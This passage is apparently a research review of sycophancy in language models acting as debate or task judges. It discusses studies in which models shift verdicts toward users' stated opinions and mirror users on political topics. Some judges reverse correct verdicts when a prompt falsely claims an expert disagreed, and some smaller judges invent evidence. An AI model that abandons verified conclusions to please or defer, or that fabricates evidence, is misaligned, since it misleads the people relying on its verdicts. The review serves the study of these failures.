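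These models do not defer to everything, and Wang and Koch conclude that sycophancy is one part of a structured process of revising judgments. But a structured process can still be unjustified, as it would be in a judge that always preferred the longer argument. A shift toward a view is justified only if its size matches the view's strength as evidence, and two of the three patterns fail that test.

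A model's own previous answer should count for very little, because the model could produce it again from the same text, yet it had the most influence of the three sources. The effect of a lone ally is even harder to explain as a response to evidence. If the copies were independent and each had the same probability q > 1/2 of being right, each supporter would add ln(q / (1 − q)) to the model's log-odds and each opponent would subtract it, so one ally against two opponents should leave the model less confident than it started. Some models may have gained confidence because the opposing arguments were poor, but that would be a response to the arguments, not to the number of allies.

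Discounting views far from the model's own is easier to defend, because strong disagreement about a case that seems clear is some reason to think the source is unreliable. Wang and Koch point out that such a view can be correct, and the model would then resist a correction it needs. They also write that proximity, ownership and headcount "are not forms of evidence". This seems too strong for headcount, because ten independent witnesses are better than one, though it is fair for three copies of the same model.

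### Does the weight follow the reliability?

A more direct test is to state how reliable a source is and check whether models follow more reliable sources more often. The best support for the evidence account comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took factual questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. As the stated accuracy of the source rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, the models followed it more often. They also followed experts and textbooks far more than they followed the user. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the professor. A model that simply deferred to the user would have sided with the user. Whether following experts also improves verdicts needs a separate test.

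A model's shift toward a stated opinion should grow with the source's reliability, and it should be zero when the source is no better than chance. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* using questions with four options, where chance is 25%. A predictor with a stated accuracy of 25% should have no effect, and one with an accuracy of 0% should push a model away from the predictor's pick. Two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, shifted substantially toward the pick in both cases. They could move away from an answer when the prompt said outright that it was wrong, so they failed because they did not work out what the stated accuracy implied.

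In the same study, hints attributed to a professor had the largest effect, and those attributed to "my friend" and "my dog" had nearly identical effects. For each source, the average shift in log-odds was roughly constant when the model's initial probability for the suggested answer was between 0.1 and 0.9. This pattern is consistent with both explanations, because Bayes' rule predicts a constant shift and so does training that rewards agreement by a fixed amount. However, the model also shifted toward the dog's answer, which has no value as evidence, and this counts against the view that the model treats a stated opinion as evidence.

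*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same set-up as the worked example. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from a source with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%. The researchers compared the model's new confidence with the confidence given by Bayes' rule. Models gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, although equally accurate advice deserves equal weight. Gemma 3 12B also changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer but only 13.1% when the prompt showed it, which resembles the pull of "your previous answer" in the moral dilemmas.

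### The same opinion from a stranger

Atwell and colleagues argue that rational updating does not account for sycophancy. They compare the effect of a user's opinion with that of a named third person's, which is useful because the prompt gives no hint that either person knows more. When the researchers asked six models directly for a probability, the user's opinion moved all six further than the third person's did, by 0.07 to 1.16 in log-odds.

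This excess varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini moved 0.32 for the third person and only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's. The smallest Llama model hardly moved for the third person and moved 1.16 more for the user. By the formula above, an independent source would have to be right 76% of the time to deserve that extra 1.16, which the model added because the opinion was stated with the word "I".

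A defender could reasonably say that users tend to know more than strangers when they ask about their own lives, but these tasks concerned other people's conversations, short moral stories and customs in various countries. A more serious limit is that the results pool all three tasks, so they do not show how large the excess is on moral judgments alone.

The researchers also trained the smallest Llama model on the answers it had given that best fit Bayes' rule. Its extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but its shift for the third person rose from about zero to 0.66. The trained model treated the two people more equally, mostly because it deferred to both.

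### Yielding when unsure

If opinions work as evidence, a judge should change its answer more often when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this with seven models on multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business. They first asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

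where p(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. H is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs split evenly between two. The researchers then offered the model a new option, which was always wrong, and recorded how often it switched.

| Questions | Switched when H = 0 | Switched when H > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
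| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

These figures are averages over the seven models. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7% of cases when it had been consistent and 77% when it had not, but on business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B was no more likely to switch when it was unsure. Models also switched more readily to plausible options than to implausible ones, as they should under Bayes' rule.

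The study labels switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and the remaining switches "uncertainty-driven conformity". Both labels are doubtful. The main experiment used a neutral prompt that asked the model to consider another option, so the model had no stated opinion to agree with. A habit of pleasing users would also cause more switching on uncertain questions. But models did abandon an answer they had given 100 times out of 100, which is hard to justify as a response to a suggestion with no reasons behind it.

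### If nobody is there to please

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried to separate the two motives by changing who would see the answer. The prompt said either that the user would see it and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. Either way, the score depended only on factual accuracy. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions, and a control task confirmed that the models could use the information about the audience. This is good evidence against the idea that models calculate whom to please in each conversation. It is weaker evidence against the training explanation, because a habit that training rewarded could persist when the user won't see the answer.

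Their results also suggest that a model that resists users' suggestions may reject good advice too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, it was correct in half of the cases, but Opus 5 adopted it in only 27%, against 98% for Sonnet 5. In two smaller open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to following users' unsupported claims. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

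All of this concerns factual questions. The researchers found that the same change had no consistent effect on excessive validation of users' moral views, so a model may follow a user on a moral question for different reasons than on a factual one.

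## The case that a judging format protects the verdict

The training and evidence accounts both assume that an opinion affects a judge in roughly the way it affects a chatbot. A third view is that sycophancy occurs mainly in conversation. A chatbot answers a user who has just told it what they think, whereas a judge that reads both sides of the road-charging debate at once has no user to agree with. If this is right, results from chat are weak evidence about debate judges, and developers can avoid most of the problem by choosing the right format.

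Part of this view is true by definition, because a judge in the blind condition has no stated opinion to follow. The stronger claim, that comparing two sides helps a judge resist an opinion that does appear in its prompt, needs evidence. Most experiments that support the judging format remove the user from the prompt, so they are weak evidence for that claim.

### The same counterargument in two formats

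Kim and Khashabi ran the most direct comparison. They sampled 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets, covering everyday common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered them with step-by-step reasoning. For each model, Kim and Khashabi picked questions that another model had answered differently, and used the other model's reasoning as the counterargument. They balanced the pairs so that the model's own answer was right about half the time (40% for GPT-4.1 nano and 46% for GPT-4o mini).

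In the conversation format, the model gave its answer, and the user's next message presented the counterargument. In the judging format, a single prompt contained the question and both answers, and the model decided which was correct. The table shows how often each model chose the counterargument's answer, first in all cases and then only when the model's original answer was right.

| Model | All cases, rebuttal | All cases, side by side | Model was right, rebuttal | Model was right, side by side |
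|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
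| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the counterargument less often in the side-by-side format. The drop was about 25 to 30 percentage points for the three Llama models, but DeepSeek V3's was small enough to be due to chance. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, accepted the counterargument more often.

The judging prompt also did not identify which answer was the model's own. Wang and Koch found that some models keep a position because the prompt labels it "your previous answer", so removing that label should, if anything, have made switching easier. Most models still switched less, which suggests that the user's message had considerable influence.

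But the judging format improved accuracy much less than it reduced acceptance. Models also became less willing to accept counterarguments that were right. When their own answer was wrong, they switched to the correct one in 66.4% of cases after a rebuttal and in 55.7% side by side. If exactly half of the original answers are right, and the model never picks a third option, the share of correct final answers is

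rebuttal: ½ × (1 − 0.452) + ½ × 0.664 ≈ 0.61

side by side: ½ × (1 − 0.311) + ½ × 0.557 ≈ 0.62

The format therefore lowered acceptance by more than 12 points and raised accuracy by less than two. Kim and Khashabi present the result more favourably by subtracting the rate of wrong switches from the rate of right ones, which gives 24.6 points for judging and 21.1 for the rebuttal. They advise users who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session. This advice is reasonable, since judging scored best of the seven formats they tried, but the format mainly made the model switch less often.

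The judging prompt also told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before it concluded, while the rebuttal prompt asked only for a letter. This difference has nothing to do with the user, but it may account for some of the judge's small advantage in accuracy, since the judge could reason before answering.

### Reasons and wording

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the rebuttal contained. Models accepted 56.1% of rebuttals with full reasoning, 43.3% when half of the sentences were cut, and 24.1% when only the answer remained. The order was the same for all eight models. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded a sample of the arguments on a 25-point scale, successful rebuttals scored on average 0.89 points higher than the answering model's original reasoning, and failed ones scored 2.58 points lower. To that extent, the models were weighing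 the arguments as a judge should.

The effect of casual wording is harder to defend. The answer-only rebuttal used formal language and asked the model to consider its earlier analysis. When the user wrote "The answer should be C" instead, acceptance rose from 24.1% to 84.5%, and models gave up 75.7% of their correct answers. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" was accepted 53.8% of the time. None of these messages gives a reason, yet the difference in acceptance between the formal rebuttal and "The answer should be C" is about five times the average difference between rebutting and judging.

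Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual assertiveness. The formal prompt's reminder of the earlier analysis may also have made the models less likely to change their answers, and "the answer should be C" could easily come from someone with the answer key. Whichever explanation is right, conversational messages have very different effects, so how much the judging format protects the verdict depends on which message it is compared with.

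All of these questions had definite answers. Models did worst on the common-sense questions, the set closest to everyday judgment calls. They accepted 61.9% of the rebuttals in that set, and they accepted right ones only 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, they accepted 45.2%, and the difference was 27 points. Factual results also may not carry over to moral questions. When Wang and Koch repeated their test of near and distant views on 17 factual items, the effect of distance was no longer statistically significant in three of four models.

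### Replying to the narrator, judging the narrator

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of presenting moral conflicts to seven models. The researchers took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked each model to evaluate "the narrator's actions" as an outside observer, using five wordings of the request and keeping the majority verdict. They then sent the same post as an ordinary user message with no instructions. GPT-4.1 classified whether each reply implied that the narrator had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

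When the narrator was the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of the critical verdicts it had given as an observer, GPT-5 dropped 40.6%, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46.3%. Claude made no changes in the other direction, and they were rare for GPT-5 (3.5%) and Llama (4.0%). This pattern is too one-sided to be due to chance alone.

On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models softened their disagreement more often than they reversed it. Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 13.2%, while moves to full agreement were rare or absent. In many replies, the models took no position. A debate judge that has to name a winner cannot partly agree or take no position, and the experiment does not show which side the models would have picked in those cases.

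Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling. The rate of withheld criticism rose by a further 12.9 points on average when the user had been lonely, and by 7.8 even when the user had been joyful. So a prompt can shift a reply without giving any opinion on the case, which is a reason not to give a judge user profiles or stored memories.

These results fit the view that sycophancy is specific to conversation. But the observer prompt asked for an evaluation, while the user's message contained only the post, so a model may have left criticism out of its reply to the user partly because the message did not ask for any. The observer's verdict is also not a neutral standard, since Claude found the narrator at fault in 94% of posts and Qwen 2.5 in 58%.

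*From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) tested whether agreement disappears when a model judges other people's conversation, using 790 questions about common misconceptions. In one format, five fairly small models had to say whether a statement was correct. In the other, they read a conversation between two speakers, neither of them the user. One speaker asked the question, the other answered it, and the model had to say whether the answering speaker was correct.

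| Model | Accepts true statement | Accepts correct speaker | Rejects false statement | Rejects incorrect speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Gemma agreed more with speakers than with statements, whether or not the speaker was right. Their overall accuracy changed by no more than 3.5 points, because the extra agreement made them more accurate when the speaker was right and less accurate when the speaker was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more critical instead. The average change was 9.24 points, counting changes in either direction.

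Three of the five models, then, still tended to agree with a person even when the user was not part of the exchange. The wording may partly explain this, since "the correct answer to this question is X" is a stricter claim than a speaker's casual reply, and a model might reasonably hold it to a higher standard. The format also resembles consultancy more than debate, because the judge hears only one speaker and never has to choose between opposing ones. The questions were factual, and Rabbani and colleagues leave moral and opinion material to later work.

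### When the user is one of the parties

Side-by-side judging can still favour the user if the user is one of the people being judged. *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* (Farzi, Dietz and Carton, 2026) used disputes between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. Four model judges read each dispute and named the editor whose behaviour was more problematic. The researchers then replaced one editor's username with "Me" in the transcript and the answer options, and changed nothing else.

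With the usernames in place, the judges blamed the attacker in 66.7% of verdicts. When the attacker was labeled "Me", that fell by 8.2 points to 58.5%. When the researchers also removed the attack from the transcript, leaving only the earlier messages, the drop was 9.9 points. The label had almost no effect on whether judges detected an attack. It had the most effect on blame, the most subjective question, and a larger effect when the judges had less evidence. Both patterns are a concern for judging moral arguments, which normally involves subjective questions and little evidence.

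The effect differed greatly between judges. With the attack visible, blame fell by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 3.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini.

Farzi and colleagues also report that up to 40.6% of verdicts that had blamed the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me". That figure overstates the effect, because the judges' answers were partly random. When the researchers removed the attack and asked judges to detect it, 17.1% of the initial "yes" verdicts changed in the same comparison, although the overall rate of "yes" stayed nearly the same. The drops of 8.2 and 9.9 points are better estimates of the effect.

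The judges seemed to get better at identifying who had made an attack when a different editor was labelled "Me", but mainly in disputes between two people, where a judge that avoids blaming "Me" can only blame the attacker. The gain was 13.1 points with two speakers and had vanished with six. A debate also has two sides, so a judge that avoids finding against the user can only find in the user's favor.

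Narrators do not always benefit from defending themselves. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict. Rewriting a post from another point of view changed 24.3% of four models' verdicts, while trivial edits changed 7.5%. Yet adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often increased the blame on the narrator. A model that simply sided with the narrator would not respond this way to such a line. Models may read unprompted self-defence as a sign of guilt, as people sometimes do.

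Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, and found that structured prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. On moral questions, a result for one judging prompt may therefore not hold for another.

### An opinion left in the judge's prompt

In practice, judges often receive more than the two sides' arguments. A developer may also pass on a reviewer's comment, a label from a cheaper model or the score of an earlier draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines earlier scores and notes about revisions, and concludes that earlier scores make the evaluation less independent. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) is closer to the road-charging example. Six models chose between two options in moral judgments, preference comparisons and debates, with prompts that presupposed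 the user's view but added no argument. The models still shifted toward that view, so forcing a choice between two options does not prevent this influence.

Judges that can check the facts themselves should be the hardest to sway. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records into a database, fixing a bug or researching a question on the web. The judges had a full record of the agent's work and tools for inspecting the result, and each dataset included an independent check of the right verdict.

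The judges assessed each of about 980 tasks three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The researchers then repeated this with one sentence added to the prompt, falsely telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and "determined with confidence" the opposite of the judge's own verdict.

The note led judges to reverse 31% of correct verdicts on average across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, and 26% when all verdicts are pooled. The rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet on a set of software bugs to 77% for Qwen on a small set of database tasks. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records were in place but deferred to the expert and failed the agent. In 67 to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful changes, the judge similarly investigated properly, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it. The smaller judges more often stopped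 investigating early or invented evidence.

The note was sometimes right, because it also opposed the judges' wrong verdicts. The overall cost depends on which verdicts it contradicts:

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Note opposes only correct verdicts | Note opposes every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
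| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The middle column assumes an attacker who knows which verdicts are right. In the last column, Sonnet loses no accuracy because its 81 helpful changes offset its 78 harmful ones. Opus drops from the most accurate judge to the least accurate when the note is added.

Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Someone who thinks opinions are evidence could object that the judge had no way of knowing the expert was fictitious, and that a confident expert review deserves some weight. That objection is fair if the judge is unsure, but weak if it has just counted the 200 records. The researchers also tried a note from a writer who claimed no authority and admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly". It still overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, or 8% when pooled.

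The judges in this experiment were not replying to a user who wanted approval or to anyone else with a stake in the result, so a shift of this size is difficult to explain as a habit of conversation. But the wording of the note mattered a lot. In a related test, Sonnet had to mark which kinds of error an agent had made. A note asserting that the errors were present led it to mark 46 to 65% of the categories it had previously left blank, while a note with only an instruction to check for them led it to mark 22 to 24%.

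These tasks had checkable results. A judge of moral arguments has nothing comparable to the 200 records to rely on, so it may be easier to sway, but Brown and colleagues did not test moral questions.

Developers could hide such notes from the judge, or tell it to ignore them. When Brown and colleagues added one line telling Sonnet to reach its own conclusion and not defer to any stated verdict, harmful changes fell from 18% to 5%, but helpful changes also fell, from 30% to 12%. This kind of instruction may not work reliably on other material. In *SWAYed by False Premises*, an explicit instruction against sycophancy sometimes made the shift toward the user larger.

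## How far a user's opinion moves verdicts on moral and political questions

The most direct way to measure how a user's opinion affects a debate judge would be to run the road-charging example as an experiment. The judge would give a verdict on a full debate about a moral or political motion, first without the user's opinion and then with one line stating it. That line would favour the first side in half of the runs and the second side in the other half. The researchers would also repeat the runs without the opinion to see how often the verdict changes by chance. No published study seems to have done all of this.

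A few studies come close to testing how a user's stated opinion affects a model's verdict on opposing arguments. *SWAYed by False Premises* included debates, but its prompts presupposed the user's view instead of stating it. Huang and Zhang added a plainly stated opinion and subtracted the effect of chance, but their vignettes contained no arguments for either side. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), the judges ruled on debates, and telling them to be more or less sycophantic, on a scale from 1 to 8, made little difference to their accuracy. But no user had given an opinion for them to agree with.

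In most other experiments, the user argues for a position, objects after the verdict, or wants advice rather than a judgment.

### An argument the user likes

In the earliest of these tests, from 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on a maths solution, a poem or an argument. They then asked again with an added line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. A score of 85%, for example, would mean that 85 of 100 texts received more positive comments when the line was added.

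The assistants gave more positive feedback on texts that the user liked or claimed to have written, and less positive feedback on texts that the user disliked. This design resembles the missing experiment because it has a blind condition and a bare opinion, and some of the texts are arguments. However, the headline scores average over maths, poems and arguments. They also count only the direction of each change, so a shift from "strong argument, one weak statistic" to "very strong argument, one weak statistic" counts as much as a complete reversal.

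There was also no opposing argument, so the test can't show whether the user's opinion would change which side wins.

### Moral ratings with a number attached

Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, measured the size of the change in ratings as well as its direction. They asked three sizes of GPT-5.4 to rate 25 morally ambiguous scenarios from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). In one scenario, a financial analyst uses unapproved software for a budget report because he believes it reduces errors. Each model rated each scenario 33 times without a cue and 33 times with each of four cues. The mild cues gave the user's view and a rating of −2 or +2. The strong cues gave a rating of −5 or +5 and added a claim of clear consensus.

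If B is the average rating without the cue, I the average with it, and T the user's rating, the movement toward the user is

|B − T| − |I − T|

A positive result means the model ended up closer to the user's opinion. The table shows the average over the five kinds of scenario, which concerned care, fairness, loyalty, authority and liberty.

| User's rating | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
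|---|---|---|---|
| −5, with a claimed consensus | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| −2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| +2 | unclear | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| +5, with a claimed consensus | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

For the largest model, the published scores for cases where the user gave a positive rating contradict the averages printed beside them. When the user gave +5, for instance, the model's average on the care scenarios rose from −2.35 to −2.03. That is 0.32 closer to the user's rating, but the paper lists it as 0.315 further away. Recalculating from the averages gives the 0.1 in the last row. The +2 results cannot be corrected in the same way.

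A shift of 2.6 points is large on this scale. On the authority scenarios, GPT-5.4 mini went from close to neutral (0.32) to clear condemnation (−3.45). But a user's strong approval had almost no effect on any model. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues suggest that training may make models condemn more readily than they excuse.

Another possible reason is the distance between the user's opinion and the model's own. Wang and Koch found that most models discount moral views far from their own, and the largest model's average rating without a cue was about −1.6, almost twice as far from +5 as from −5. Distance would also explain why mini moved much further toward +2 than toward +5. It does not explain why mini moved 3.8 points toward −5 on the authority scenarios, where it had started more than five points away.

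The number a user gives also seems to affect the model's rating. GPT-5.4 rated the fairness scenarios −3.43 on average without a cue. When the user said that the act was not OK and rated it −2, the model's average rose to −2.46, a less harsh verdict. Simply siding with the user's condemnation would not explain this shift. The model may have moved toward the number itself, much as the models in Yao and colleagues' control moved toward an answer that the prompt only mentioned. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues did not test a number without an opinion, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

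In a small follow-up to their test of planted positions on moral dilemmas, Wang and Koch included a control that gave the planted position a neutral label instead of attributing it to the user. GPT-5.4 preferred the position in 5.0% of trials with the neutral label and in 11.7% when it was attributed to the user. The rate rose from 10.8% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and fell from 23.3% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Each condition had 120 trials or fewer, so the differences for the two GPT-5.4 models could easily be due to chance.

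Some models mention the user's wishes when they reason about moral choices. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) quotes DeepSeek-V3.2 as reasoning that saving six people is normally better than saving five, but that "the user's happiness is a factor". The user's happiness is not evidence about whom to save, so this looks like sycophancy rather than updating on evidence. But a preference stated in such a task may look like an instruction, and a model's stated reasons do not always match what caused its choice.

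### Both sides of the same quarrel

In *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the user tells one side of a story without stating an opinion. The researchers took 1,591 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster not to be in the wrong, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each from the other person's point of view. In one original post, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Eleven models read each version separately and had to say only whether the poster was at fault.

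On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40%, and Llama 3 8B in 68%. One account in each pair presents its author as the wrongdoer, so Cheng and colleagues interpret clearing both parties as a sign that the model affirms whoever is asking.

There are other explanations. A model that answered "not at fault" to 69% of posts at random would clear both parties in 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48%, of pairs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports an extreme version of this problem in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. They gave almost every post the same label, so their scores on this test reflected a preference for that label rather than a moral judgment. The two accounts in a pair may also leave out different facts, and each narrator might be blameless if their own account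 were complete.

A better check is to rewrite the posts in the third person, so that the user is no longer a party to the quarrel. If the models were favoring the user, they should then clear both parties much less often. Cheng and colleagues tried this as a remedy, but the rate of clearing both parties hardly changed, going from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the story being told from one side, whoever tells it.

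Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when the narrator was the user, even in the same Llama model, but their models wrote free replies and could avoid criticizing the narrator by not mentioning fault. The models in *ELEPHANT* had to choose a label. A debate judge also has to choose, and it receives both accounts first, so the 48% is a poor estimate of how often such a judge would side with the user.

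### Policy questions and political arguments

Pradhan and colleagues studied policy questions that are closer to debate motions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each of six models to pick a side, as a blind verdict. In new conversations, a user leaned toward one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported. Half the difference between the scores for the two leans measures how far the replies follow the user, with 4 meaning completely.

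Three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B, mostly followed the user on public policy, and only Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B each gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. When the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A model that avoids taking sides in conversation can therefore have a strong preference that would show up if it were used as a judge.

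Models that followed the user's opinion may not have changed their own positions. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a model's own side from its internal activations while it processed the user's request. For Ministral, which followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, the classifier was right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for guessing. This result fits better with the model deferring to the user than with it accepting the user's opinion as evidence, though a model could keep a record of its old view after revising it.

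All six models promoted their own views most strongly on moral scenarios and least strongly on public policy. Results from political questions may therefore overstate how much a user can shift a moral verdict, at least when the model is giving advice.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, privatisation, veganism and the record of recent Brazilian presidents. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided, in conversations of five turns. Another model then judged which position the last reply took. The researchers counted a model as mirroring the user on a topic if it agreed with the claim when the user agreed and disagreed with it when the user disagreed.

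The median model mirrored the user on 50% of the topics when the user stated a position and kept asking for the model's opinion, and on 78.9% when the user argued the position without asking for an opinion.

| Model | User asks for an opinion | User argues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
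| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |

The 38 topics include six on which the science is settled, such as the shape of the Earth, and models rarely adopted the user's view on those when asked for their opinion. A model that mirrored the user on 19 topics, none of them scientific, would have a rate of 50% overall but 59% on the other 32. Nearly all the large models mirrored the user on euthanasia, online betting and veganism. Most of them supported same-sex marriage whichever side the user took, until the user began to argue.

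The higher figure is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect persuasion. Nogueira and colleagues call mirroring an arguing user sycophancy, but this user had five turns to present facts and examples, and, unlike in a real debate, nobody presented the other side. A reader with no wish to please anyone could agree with both versions of the user after hearing a different case from each.

The same problem affects *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025), which tested four models on 62 propositions from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on political values. The models rated each proposition on a scale from −2 to 2, first on its own and then with an argument for or against it in the prompt. Adding the argument changed the answers by an average of 0.48 to 1.07 points, depending on the model. When the argument came after the model had answered, the changes ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 points.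 Averaged over the four models, arguments against a proposition changed the answer by 0.72 points when they were in the prompt and by 1.22 points when they came after the answer. This agrees with other evidence that models yield more to objections than to opinions they see beforehand.

These are absolute changes, so movements away from the argument and random variation add to the total instead of cancelling. More importantly, a judge is supposed to respond to arguments. Kaur found that stronger arguments tended to have more influence and presents this as a feature of sycophancy, but a fair judge's verdicts would show the same pattern. Isolating sycophancy would require subtracting the effect of the same argument from someone other than the user, which Kaur did not test.

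The effect of a user's opinion depended heavily on the topic. Models kept their verdicts on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but easily changed them on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. The second question is much more like the motions people debate.

### Verdicts under challenge

The largest study of judges in particular is *Jagged Judges*, which Meta researchers published in August 2026. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI 14 judging tasks, drawn from six datasets on safety, toxic language, AI-written text and replies to political prompts. Each model judged every item on a two-way scale, such as safe or unsafe, and on a scale from 1 to 5. A user then challenged the verdict for up to ten turns. On the five-point scale, a verdict generally had to move at least two points to count as a flip.

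Without pressure, 2 to 9% of verdicts flipped. Scripted pushback flipped 25 to 71%, and a second model that adapted its arguments to the conversation flipped 62 to 91%.

Both ranges come from the harshest conditions. The 25 to 71% range applies only to the two-way tasks in which the user claimed that three reviewers all disagreed with the judge. When the user gave their own contrary view with one argument, the rate ranged from 2 to 44% across the tasks, even after ten turns. The 62 to 91% range counts an item as flipped if any of three persuaders succeeded. A single persuader flipped an average of 54.5% of verdicts on the two-way scale and 44.5% on the five-point scale.

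One message from the user, with a contrary view and an argument, flipped 19.4% of two-way verdicts and 5.8% of five-point ones. Attributing the view to an expert raised these rates only to 21.5% and 6.2%. The political tasks were more sensitive than most, as these averages over the nine judges after ten turns show:

| Political task | Plain repeat | Doubt only | User's view and argument | Expert's view and argument | Three reviewers | Any of three persuaders |
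|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply hedge? (yes or no) | 0.1% | 11.9% | 30.1% | 39.1% | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| How much does it hedge? (1–5) | 0.0% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 16.1% | 31.6% | 71.9% |
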